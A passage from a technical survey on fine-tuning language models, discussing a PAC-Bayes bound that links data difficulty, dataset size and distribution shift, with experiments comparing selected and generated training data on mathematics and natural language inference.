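Selection and generation both change how many examples the student trains on, how closely those examples resemble the test, and how much the student must change to fit them. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine these factors in one inequality and use it to explain why some studies recommend easy fine-tuning data and others hard data.

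### A bound on test error

With the loss on each answer defined as before, the average loss over the n training examples is the training error, written $\hat R_S$. The average over everything the test distribution could produce is the test error, $R_{\text{test}}$. The inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\hat R_S \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{pre}})+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{5}{2}\ln n+8}{2n-1}} \;+\; C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})$$

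Here C is the largest value the loss can take, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of training examples.

The square-root term covers the generalisation gap, the difference between the student's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. The term grows with the distance that fine-tuning moves the model. Training involves random choices, so Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the parameters before and after fine-tuning as random, with distributions $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}$. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and has no upper limit. The term has the number of training examples, n, in its denominator, so quadrupling n roughly halves it.

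The last term covers the extrapolation gap, the extra error from testing on a different distribution. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. It runs from 0 to 1. If 30% of the test problems are geometry and the training source contains no geometry, the distance is at least 0.30, and more examples from the same source do not reduce it.

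The proof combines two known results. PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the late 1990s, bounds the error on the training distribution by the training error plus the square-root term. The second result is that the average of any quantity between 0 and C can differ between two distributions by at most C × TV.

An example with invented inputs, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, shows how the two terms trade off. In it, easy training data moves the model a KL distance of 50 and lies 0.30 from the test distribution, while hard data moves it 500 and lies 0.10 away. For 2,000 easy examples, the numerator is 50 + 3 + 19 + 8 = 80 and the denominator is 3,999, so the generalisation term is √0.020, or 0.14.

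| Training data | n | Generalisation term | Extrapolation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Easy | 32,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Hard | 32,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Easy data has a slightly lower sum than hard data at 2,000 examples, but a much higher one at 32,000. With these inputs, the two sums are equal at about 2,500 examples. The sum for easy data never falls below 0.30, however many examples are added.

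### Difficulty and dataset size

Liu, Chen and colleagues derived the bound after finding that no difficulty level was best in every case. They split three datasets of model-written reasoning into thirds by solution length, their proxy for difficulty, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on each third. They used 500 problems from MATH to test the models trained on mathematics, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to test those trained on science.

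| Dataset | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Dataset size alone does not explain these results. Easy data did best on the two larger datasets, with 200,000 examples each, but not on OpenR1-Math, which has about 94,000. However, the difficulty thirds are relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may be as hard as the middle third of another.

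Removing a tenth of the data gave a clearer pattern. On small samples of OpenR1-Math, dropping the longest solutions raised accuracy compared with training on the whole sample. On large samples it lowered accuracy, and dropping the shortest solutions helped instead. The researchers think this dependence on sample size is one reason large-scale filtering often does no better than random selection.

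They then varied training set size and difficulty separately, using solution length as the measure of difficulty. They sorted OpenMath's 3.2 million worked solutions into seven bands, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000, and drew training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each band. They measured the gain over the original model, averaged over the MATH problems and two other mathematics tests. At any fixed size, the gain rose with difficulty to a peak and then fell. The peak moved towards harder data as the training set grew, and gains from easy data levelled off sooner. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited from a wider range of difficulty than the 1.5B version.

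The pattern also held for proxies other than length. When the researchers sorted examples by the original model's loss, the best range moved from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with a lot. When they sorted by how often a much larger model failed the problem, the best range moved from failure rates below 25% to rates between 25% and 50%. They found similar trends with Llama-3.2-3B, and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on science questions.

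The researchers trained for one pass through the data in batches of 64, so a run on 1,000 examples had about 16 updates and a run on 128,000 had 2,000. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may come from the extra updates. An example from the longest band also has at least 16 times as many tokens as one from the shortest, so a developer limited by compute rather than by the number of examples would find hard data less attractive than it appears in the grid.

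Length is also a doubtful proxy for difficulty outside mathematics. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models, using a statistical method from school testing that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Answer length correlated with this measure at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These correlations are for the length of a benchmark's answer, which may not track the length of a reasoning chain, but they weaken the science results more than the mathematics ones.

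### Arithmetic puzzles with a known number of steps

Liu, Chen and colleagues used iGSM to control difficulty exactly. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built this program for *Physics of Language Models* to write school-style word problems. In one problem, each travel backpack has 7 calculators, each multi-day pack has 8 times as many, and each rucksack has 22 times as many hole punchers as those two packs have calculators combined. The question is how many hole punchers a rucksack has. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, which keeps the numbers small. So 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10, 10 + 7 = 17, and 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6. The difficulty is the number of operations in the solution, which is four here because the program counts writing down the first value as one.

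The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on puzzles with two to eight operations, using 2,000 puzzles for each number of operations, to teach it the format. They then fine-tuned copies on puzzles of a single difficulty and tested them on 50 puzzles at each difficulty from 2 to 20 operations, averaging over three random seeds. A weaker starting model was first trained only on puzzles with two to six operations.

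The overall results matched the OpenMath grid, and the scores at each difficulty level show why. Copies of the model trained on 6-operation puzzles improved on easy tests but got worse on hard ones, and their overall score fell. With too few training puzzles, copies trained on 14-operation puzzles got worse at every level, including on easy puzzles the model could already solve. With more data, training on hard puzzles began to raise scores on hard tests, while training on easy puzzles helped little.

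Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in performance from training on easy data to the extrapolation gap, and the drop from training on scarce hard data to the generalisation gap. Training error had converged in these runs, so they rule out unfinished learning of the hard examples as the cause. The same reasoning explains why the stronger starting model did best with harder training puzzles than the weaker one did. A stronger model needs to change less to fit a given training set, so its KL term is smaller.

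Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives more weight to tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. Like the token masking described earlier, it keeps the student closer to its starting point. In the same puzzle experiments, it beat ordinary fine-tuning when there was too little data for the difficulty of the puzzles, but its gains levelled off sooner, and ordinary fine-tuning overtook it once there was enough data.

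Kordi and colleagues found comparable losses on real benchmarks. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty and fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one band at a time. Training helped most on bands of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell as the gap in difficulty widened in either direction, sometimes below that of the original model. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest band lowered scores on easy questions. Each band held only about 75 to 1,200 examples, so these experiments are all at the small end of the Liu grid, where, going by its pattern, hard data should do badly.

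### Exact answers for simple classifiers

An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, but for a simple enough model, researchers can calculate the error itself. *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 study of a one-layer classifier, found that it is better to keep hard examples when data is abundant and easy ones when it is scarce.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extended this to training labels that may be wrong. In its model, each input is a list of random numbers, and its true label is the side of a plane it falls on. A generator labels the training examples using a plane tilted away from the true one. A selector uses a third plane to choose which examples to keep, and treats inputs close to that plane as hard. The student is a linear classifier fitted to the kept examples.

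The quality of the generator is ρ, the cosine of the angle between its plane and the true one, and its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho$$

A generator with ρ = 0.9 therefore mislabels about 14% of examples. Dohmatob and colleagues derived an exact formula for the student's error when the numbers of examples and input features are both very large. The formula was off by 1.8% on average across 15 simulated settings.

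When data is plentiful and a developer must keep a fixed share of it, the formula favours hard examples if the generator is accurate and easy examples if it is not, provided the selector is accurate in both cases. The researchers also found that keeping just the hard examples beat training on everything only when data was abundant and the generator was accurate.

An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tested the idea by having a trained model relabel the images and choose which to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when that model was trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million.

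Dohmatob and colleagues' account of language models relies on other people's results. In one set, Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full 59,000 they were selected from. In another, scores on only the hardest AIME questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues treat the model as an accurate generator for typical AIME questions and a poor one for the hardest. This interpretation fits the scores, but they chose it after seeing them. The training sets also came from different sources, and one with 114,000 examples led to a lower score than one with 10,000.

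Other work on simple models partly supports this. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) uses a linear theory to define the value of generated examples as the information they add minus the errors they introduce. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds that generated data helps when its bias is small and harms when the mismatch dominates. In its experiments with small language models, of 16 to 51 million parameters, training on 90% synthetic data hurt the larger models more at small and intermediate budgets, because they fitted the biased data more closely. *Useful to Whom?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares keeping easy examples with covering the full range. The point at which covering the full range became better shifted when the researchers doubled the network's width, even though the selected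 images stayed the same.

### Applying the bound to selection and generation

Liu, Chen and colleagues did not compare selected data with generated data, so what their bound implies for that comparison is inference.

Selection changes the training distribution and lowers n. Suppose the pool has 32,000 examples and the values given above for easy data, a KL distance of 50 and a distance of 0.30 from the test. Keeping only 2,000 examples raises the generalisation term from 0.04 to 0.14. If the KL distance stays the same, the selected examples must be at least 0.10 closer to the test than the pool, or the bound gets worse. The pool also limits how close they can get, because selection cannot add kinds of question it lacks.

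Generation can add the missing kinds of question and also raise n, the number of independent examples. A hundred rephrasings of one seed question do not count as a hundred examples, because they are not independent. Generation can also introduce wrong answers, which increase the distance term because TV compares questions and answers together. If the test has only correct answers and a share e of the training answers are wrong, the distance is at least e.

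The teacher's accuracy can then decide which approach has the lower bound. Take the error rates estimated earlier for Chan and colleagues' teacher, about 5% in grade-school mathematics and 23% in SQL. Suppose that the generated questions match the test perfectly and that every set moves the student a KL distance of 50. Compare 32,000 unchecked generated examples with 2,000 selected ones that lie 0.10 from the test:

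| Training set | Generalisation term | Extrapolation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 selected | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 32,000 generated, SQL | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 32,000 generated, mathematics | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Selection does slightly better than generation for SQL, but generation does much better for mathematics. Checking the generated SQL answers and discarding the wrong ones could put generation ahead for SQL too, if enough examples remained.

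Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, studied a bound of this kind for image classifiers, which weighs the distance between real and generated images against the benefit of a larger training set. They trained each generator only on the classifier's own data, so it brought in no outside knowledge. On five of six datasets, generators whose images were further from the real ones tended to help less. Most of the largest gains were no bigger than those from simple alterations of the real images, such as cropping and flipping.

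Experiments on language models suggest that wrong answers do less harm than the bound implies. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on different solutions to the MATH training problems. The model scored 17% on the test after training on human-written solutions, 23% after training on generated solutions with correct final answers, and 19% after training on generated solutions that all ended in the wrong answer. A dataset with only wrong answers is at the largest possible distance, 1, from a test with only right ones, yet training on it gave a higher score than training on the correct human solutions.

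Part of the reason is that a solution with a wrong final answer can be mostly right. Chandra and colleagues judged that six of the ten wrong solutions they inspected had only minor problems. When they mixed in solutions that were flawed throughout, accuracy fell to 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were.

The other part may be the generalisation term. The student's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on the generated ones, flawed or not. Fitting text to which the student already assigns high probability should change the student less, so generated answers may lower the KL term even as their errors raise the distance. Rewording the human solutions with a larger model raised the student's score from 17% to 20%, although it barely changed their perplexity for the student, from 4.00 to 3.87.

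Errors in training solutions may also matter less for harder tests. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), training only on correct solutions beat training on a mix of correct and incorrect ones by 4.78% on AIME 2024, but the mix was ahead by 1.66% on the hard subset.

### What the bound cannot establish

The dataset with the lower upper bound can still have the higher error. In the first table, the bounds at 2,000 examples are 0.46 for hard data and 0.44 for easy data, but the actual errors could be 0.05 for hard data and 0.20 for easy data.

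The explanation also depends on harder data raising the KL term. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that their proposition does not imply this. They call their use of the proposition interpretive, reasoning that a harder task may require the model to take in more information that it lacked. They did not measure the KL distance in any experiment, so the rising generalisation term is an assumption that fits the results.

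The distance term fits the puzzle experiments poorly. The test set gave equal weight to 19 levels of difficulty, and each training set came from a single level. The total variation distance between them is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, whether the training puzzles had 6 operations or 14. Total variation measures only how much two distributions overlap, not how far apart the non-overlapping parts are. Explaining why 14-operation puzzles prepare a model better for 20-operation ones requires a distance on which 14 is closer to 20 than 6 is.

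For the same reason, the bound can't predict successful transfer between datasets with no overlap. Ye and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on puzzles with at most 21 operations, and it solved about 80% of the longest puzzles they tested, which had up to 32. The distance between the training puzzles and these longer ones is 1, so with C = 1 the bound only guarantees that the error is at most 1. The model that learned to write recipes after fine-tuning on poems is a similar case.

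The bound is also loose for models of ordinary size. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gets useful guarantees from this theory for models that classify text as safe or unsafe, but only by compressing the fine-tuning update drastically. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it reduces the update from 576 bits to 80, which lowers the cap on the KL term from about 410 to 63 under the paper's formula. The invented values of 500 and 50 are therefore realistic only for updates of that size. An update of a million bits, still tiny for such a model, would have a cap of about 690,000. With 32,000 examples, the generalisation term would then be 3.3, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

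The assumptions are also hard to meet. The loss must have a maximum, but −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training examples must be drawn independently, but they are not when a selection rule removes near-duplicates by comparing candidates with each other, or when a generator builds new prompts from its earlier output. The starting model must not depend on the training sample, which is hard to guarantee when the sample comes from public datasets that may have been in the pretraining data.

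Worst cases can also be far from typical ones. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, proved that if generated data misses part of the real distribution, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on the generated data and as wrong as possible on the missing part. They built such a classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error was at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Yet among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. No amount of generated data rules out the bad classifier, so whether training finds it depends on the model's architecture, its starting point and the optimiser.

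A developer also cannot yet use the bound to choose a difficulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that a simple fitted model can approximate the best difficulty for clean synthetic data such as the puzzles, but they leave open how to find it efficiently for real data.

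## Experiments that test both approaches on one task

Determining whether selected or generated examples transfer better requires an experiment in which both are candidates for the same places in one training set, not just an upper bound on error. Stacey and colleagues ran the most complete such experiment, on a single task, natural language inference (NLI). They posted the paper in 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a conference on language processing.

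### Natural language inference

In NLI, a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is true, entailment means that the hypothesis must be true, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. For example, if the premise is "A choir is singing in a church", then "People are making music" is entailed, "The church is silent" is a contradiction, and "The church has cracks in the ceiling" is neutral.

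The training data in this experiment is SNLI, a set of about 550,000 such pairs. Its premises are image captions, and paid annotators wrote the hypotheses. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) note in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* that annotators leave stylistic traces in the hypotheses they write, and a model can often guess the label from these without looking at the premise. A model that relies on those traces will do well on SNLI's test questions and badly on pairs written under different instructions. This makes NLI a good task for studying OOD performance, and there are many NLI datasets to test on.

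### How the two approaches competed

Stacey and colleagues used three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R. Customers can choose the examples used to fine-tune these models but control little else. They cannot change the training objective, which rules out remedies such as masking tokens.

The baseline was a model fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI examples, up to 15% of which each method then replaced. Four methods made use of existing data:

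- Uncertainty selection took the examples on which the baseline model was least sure of the label.
- Difficulty selection took the examples that the untuned model rated hardest on a scale from 1 to 10.
- Misclassified selection took examples that the baseline model got wrong.
- Concatenation joined three hypotheses about the same premise into one. The new label is contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and otherwise entailment.

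The measure of uncertainty is again entropy, this time over the three possible labels instead of the whole vocabulary.

The other four methods used generated examples. For the "short and simple" set, the untuned model wrote one-sentence premises and hypotheses for 51 kinds of text, such as a legal contract, a joke or a radio podcast. The "long and simple" set had four-sentence premises. For the "long and complex" set, the prompts also told the model to tie the hypothesis to two sentences of the premise, for instance by contradicting one and mentioning something related to the other. The last set reused pairs that an older GPT-3 model had written for the kinds of text in MNLI, a more varied NLI dataset, and the untuned model only labelled them. The model labelled each example eight times, and the researchers kept only the examples whose eight labels all agreed.

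Every model was tested on SNLI and eleven OOD sets. The GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on six of these, which form the harder group. Three are rounds of ANLI, whose writers set out to fool a model. People and a model produced WANLI together. COPA-NLI tests whether a model can tell which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The sixth, the implied part of INLI, requires inferring what a text suggests but doesn't state. In one pair, neighbours whisper as a woman throws litter on her overgrown lawn, and the model should conclude that they dislike how she keeps her property. The easier group consists of two test sets from MNLI, the fact-checking set FEVER, the science set SciTail and the rest of INLI.

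### Results for GPT-4o-mini

Each accuracy below is an average over five runs, except the untuned model's, which comes from one.

| Training set | SNLI | Harder OOD tests | Easier OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 SNLI examples (baseline) | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Random replacement | 92.6 | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Uncertainty selection | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Difficulty selection | 92.7 | 60.5 | 79.9 |
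| Misclassified selection | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Concatenation | 92.6 | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Generated, short and simple | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Generated, long and simple | 92.5 | 58.4 | 82.5 |
| Generated, MNLI kinds of text | 92.6 | 58.9 | 83.2 |
| Generated, long and complex | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 7.5 points on SNLI but lowered them by 5.1 on the harder tests and 3.4 on the easier ones. A developer who looked only at SNLI, the in-distribution test, would not see these losses. They would also have no reason to prefer any of these training sets, because all the fine-tuned models score within about half a point of one another on SNLI.

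Uncertainty selection raised scores by 1.5 points on the harder group of OOD tests and by less than one point on the easier group. Simple generated data raised scores by 3.7 points on the easier group but lowered them by 0.8 on the harder one. Complex generated data raised scores by 1.3 points on the harder group and 2.6 on the easier one, so it was about level with the best selection method on the harder tests and two points ahead on the easier ones.

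With five runs per method, generated data produced statistically significant gains on the easier group, as did complex generated data on the harder group. The gain from uncertainty selection was not significant. It became significant in a repeat with twenty runs, but shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9 (60.5 against 59.6 for the baseline). The tests compare each method only with the baseline, so the small gap between uncertainty selection and complex generation on the harder group is best treated as a tie.

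No fine-tuned model matched the untuned model's score of 64.8 on the harder group. The best training set, chosen by uncertainty selection, recovered 1.5 of the 5.1 points lost in fine-tuning. Part of the loss may come from a change in how the model answers. The untuned model saw three worked examples with written-out reasoning before each question, while the fine-tuned models learned to answer without reasoning. The experiment can't separate the effect of dropping the reasoning from the effect of training on SNLI. For a developer choosing between the two set-ups, the fine-tuned models score lower on the harder group whatever the cause, but the untuned model costs more per question because it needs more text.

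### Which tests the gains came from

Most of uncertainty selection's average gain on the harder group came from one test, COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.7%. The change on the other five tests averaged about a quarter of a point. Over twenty runs, COPA-NLI accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the other five tests again rose by about a quarter of a point on average. The COPA-NLI baseline was barely above the 50% that guessing would give, since half of the questions have the answer "entailment".

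Complex generated data added between 2.0 and 3.4 points on each of the three ANLI rounds and almost nothing on the other three tests. The two training sets therefore raised scores on different tests, even though their averages on the harder group were nearly the same.

The loss from simple generated data comes from a single test, the implied part of INLI, where the short and simple set cut accuracy from 61.4% to 52.0%. Without that test, the average over the harder group would have risen from 59.3 to 60.2. The researchers attribute the weak result on the harder tests to the simple relationships in the generated pairs. That fits the INLI result, since a model trained on literal entailments may become less likely to accept an implied one. It does not explain why the same data raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the first round of ANLI and by 3.5 points on WANLI.

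About half of the gain on the easier group came from SciTail, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 81.7%. The untuned model had scored 84.6%, so the generated data mostly restored accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On FEVER, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.2% after fine-tuning and returned to 73.5% with generated data. On the explicit part of INLI, it fell from 87.3% to 80.2% and then rose to 84.8%.

This pattern may have little to do with new topics. The untuned model had given every generated example its label eight times out of eight. About 1,500 training examples therefore trained the student to answer as it already did, which could have kept it closer to its starting point, much as training on its own solutions did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Generated data for the kinds of text in MNLI's matched test also did no better on that test than data for unrelated kinds of text (87.8% against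 87.9%), although it should have if generated data worked by bringing the training set closer to the test. Running the eight-vote labelling on ordinary SNLI pairs and training on the ones that pass would help separate the two explanations.

### Difficulty and label errors

The researchers inspected 50 training examples from each method, scored their difficulty from 1 to 10, and counted the labels they thought were wrong.

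| Source of examples | Average difficulty | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI data | 3.84 | 4% |
| Generated, short and simple | 3.40 | 4% |
| Difficulty selection | 4.44 | 16% |
| Generated, long and complex | 4.52 | 12% |
| Uncertainty selection | 5.26 | 24% |
| Misclassified selection | 5.92 | 54% |

Harder examples had more labelling errors, whether they were selected or generated. Selecting examples the model got wrong led to the most errors, because a good model's correct answer to a mislabelled example counts as a mistake. Uncertainty selection shares a third of its examples with that method but has less than half the error rate. On these figures, about 360 of its 1,500 examples had wrong labels, compared with about 60 for random SNLI examples. The numbers are rough because people disagree about NLI labels, one of the researchers made these judgements, and the gap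 between 12% and 16% is two examples out of 50.

When the researchers limited uncertainty selection to examples that the model had labelled correctly, the score on the harder group fell from 61.1 to 59.5, slightly below the baseline, and the score on the easier group rose from 80.3 to 80.9. They presume that the restriction removed the more complex examples along with the errors.

For generated data, the eight-vote filter mattered only when the examples were complex. It raised the long and complex set's score on the harder group from 58.6 to 60.9, and most of that gain came from the implied part of INLI and the third round of ANLI. Such filters tend to discard difficult questions, but here the wrong labels it removed seem to have been the greater problem. The filter made almost no difference on the pairs written by the older GPT-3 model.

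### Gemini and Command R

The researchers could not get label probabilities from Gemini or Command R, so they could not run uncertainty selection on these models and tested only generated data. Only the GPT-4o-mini results therefore compare selected and generated examples.

| Model | Training set | Harder OOD tests | Easier OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None (untuned) | 76.9 | 79.2 |
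| | Baseline | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| | Generated, short and simple | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| | Generated, long and complex | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| Command R | Baseline | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| | Generated, short and simple | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| | Generated, long and complex | 58.2 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered Gemini's score on the harder group by 11 points, twice the drop for GPT-4o-mini. Using complex generated data recovered 2.8 of those points, leaving Gemini 8.1 points below its untuned score. On COPA-NLI alone, the untuned model scored 92.3% and the best fine-tuned version 76.3%. On the easier group, plain fine-tuning improved Gemini's score, and generated data added about two more points.

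With Command R, generated data still helped on the easier tests, but both kinds lowered the score on the harder ones. To save time, the researchers trained Command R on examples written by GPT-4o-mini, so it was the only model that did not learn from its own labels. If generated data works partly by keeping a model's answers close to its earlier ones, it should help Command R least. But Command R also differs from the others in architecture, pretraining and default number of passes through the data (one, against two for GPT-4o-mini and thirteen for Gemini), and any of these could be responsible.

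### Other budgets and other training data

Changing the amount of SNLI data affected scores as much as some of the selection methods did. With 5,000 examples instead of 10,000, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.3 points lower on SNLI, the same on the harder group and 1.3 points higher on the easier group, at 80.9. That beats uncertainty selection's 80.3 and costs half as much. With 20,000 examples, the score on the easier group fell to 79.2. This fits the idea that more data from one source narrows the generalisation gap without affecting the extrapolation gap.

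When the researchers raised the share of the training set replaced with uncertain examples from 15% to 30%, the score on the harder group dropped to 59.4, and at 45% it was 60.2. The score on the easier group rose steadily to 81.3. The researchers suspect that difficult examples become over-represented, although that does not explain why the easier tests kept improving. Choosing to remove the examples the model was surest about made little difference.

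The results change when the training set is MNLI, which already covers five kinds of text. Stacey and colleagues repeated the main comparison with it and moved SNLI into the easier group of tests.

| Training set (GPT-4o-mini) | Harder OOD tests | Easier OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MNLI examples | 56.8 | 85.6 |
| Uncertainty selection | 58.2 | 85.6 |
| Generated, short and simple | 56.5 | 85.6 |
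| Generated, long and complex | 58.3 | 85.9 |

Generated data no longer brought a large gain on the easier group. The researchers suggest that the variety of generated text helps less when the pool is already varied. On the harder group, uncertainty selection and complex generation both gained about 1.5 points, as they had with SNLI. This time uncertainty selection's gain did not depend on COPA-NLI, where every model scored about 50%. Uncertainty selection added around two points on each ANLI round and on the implied part of INLI, so it looks more useful than it did from the SNLI results alone.

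Stacey and colleagues also tried uncertainty selection on mathematics, using 10,000 training problems from Calc-Ape210k and seven other mathematics tests. They did not try generated data there, so these results do not compare the two approaches. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the seven tests from 15.9% to 19.1%. Accuracy was 19.3% when uncertain examples made up 15% of the training set and 19.9% when they made up half. Nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning came from one test, MinervaMath, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 36.4%. The gain from selection is also fragile, since about half of it came from AMC23, a set of competition problems on which the model trained with selection scored 19.0%, still below the untuned model's 20.0%. The researchers did not train the models to write out their reasoning, which probably explains why all these scores are so low.

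### Generated data against whole existing datasets

Two earlier studies made a broader comparison on a much larger scale. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues compared 685,000 generated NLI examples with the datasets a developer would otherwise have picked. They used one language model to write premises of two lengths in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. They then adapted a second model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, on MNLI to write a hypothesis and a label for each premise. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of the generated examples by hand. The generated label matched the majority label in 80% of cases, and in 90% of those where all three agreed.

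They fine-tuned three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and tested them on TRUE, a collection of eleven datasets for judging whether a text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply, is consistent with its source. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so random guessing scores 50%.

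| Training set | T5 small (60M parameters) | T5 large (770M) | T5 XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three together | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Generated | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Generated data beat the best single dataset by 6.9 points for the smallest model, 3.3 for the middle one and 2.0 for the largest. The three existing datasets combined are a more informative comparison, because they contain about 656,000 examples, close to the size of the generated set. Generated data beat that combination by 6.7 points for the smallest model and less than 0.1 for the largest. The larger model may already have learned in pretraining much of what the varied generated text teaches a small one. Quantity does not explain the result against MNLI, since a generated set cut to MNLI's size, 392,000 examples, did almost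 as well as the full one.

On the datasets' own test questions, the ranking usually reversed. T5 XXL scored 73.4% on ANLI's adversarial test questions when trained on ANLI, and 57.9% when trained on generated data. Even training on WANLI, a different dataset, gave a higher score than generated data, at 60.0%. So generated data was strongest on a new application of the task and weaker on deliberately difficult questions. Stacey and colleagues later found a similar pattern with 1,500 examples.

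Hosseini and colleagues chose between whole datasets, not individual examples, so the best possible selection from the 656,000 existing examples might have done better than the mixture. Stacey and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini at about $5 for their 10,000 examples and $340 with the larger generated set added.

### When generated data fails on new documents

Generating data does not guarantee variety. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) re-evaluated several generation methods under the same conditions on the task of judging whether a summary is consistent with its source article. Most of the older methods introduced errors into human-written summaries. FactCC used rules, such as swapping names or numbers. FactEdit and Falsesum blanked out phrases and had a model fill them in. DocNLI replaced words and names. The paper's own method instead had models of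 various sizes summarise articles and asked FLAN-PaLM 540B to label each summary as consistent or not.

The researchers fine-tuned T5-11B on 100,000 examples for each method, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They counted tests on the same kind of article as in-domain, and tests on XSum, a separate collection of news articles with summaries, as out-of-domain. For comparison, T5-11B fine-tuned on ANLI had an AUC of 81.1 in-domain and 85.0 out-of-domain.

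| Training data | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (existing data) | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum gained 6.1 points on familiar articles and lost 15.3 on unfamiliar ones. It would have ranked first if the test had included only CNN and Daily Mail articles. Adding ANLI to the training data reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Falsesum's out-of-domain score rose to 75.4, and FactCC's to 81.3. With T5-11B, TrueTeacher was the only method that beat ANLI on both kinds of articles. With the smaller T5-base, a mixture of DocNLI and ANLI also did, by 0.6 points out-of-domain.

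TrueTeacher's success on XSum deserves some caution. Gekhman and colleagues used XSum to train the models that wrote its summaries, then had them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The student had not seen the articles in the out-of-domain tests, but it may have been familiar with the style of summary.

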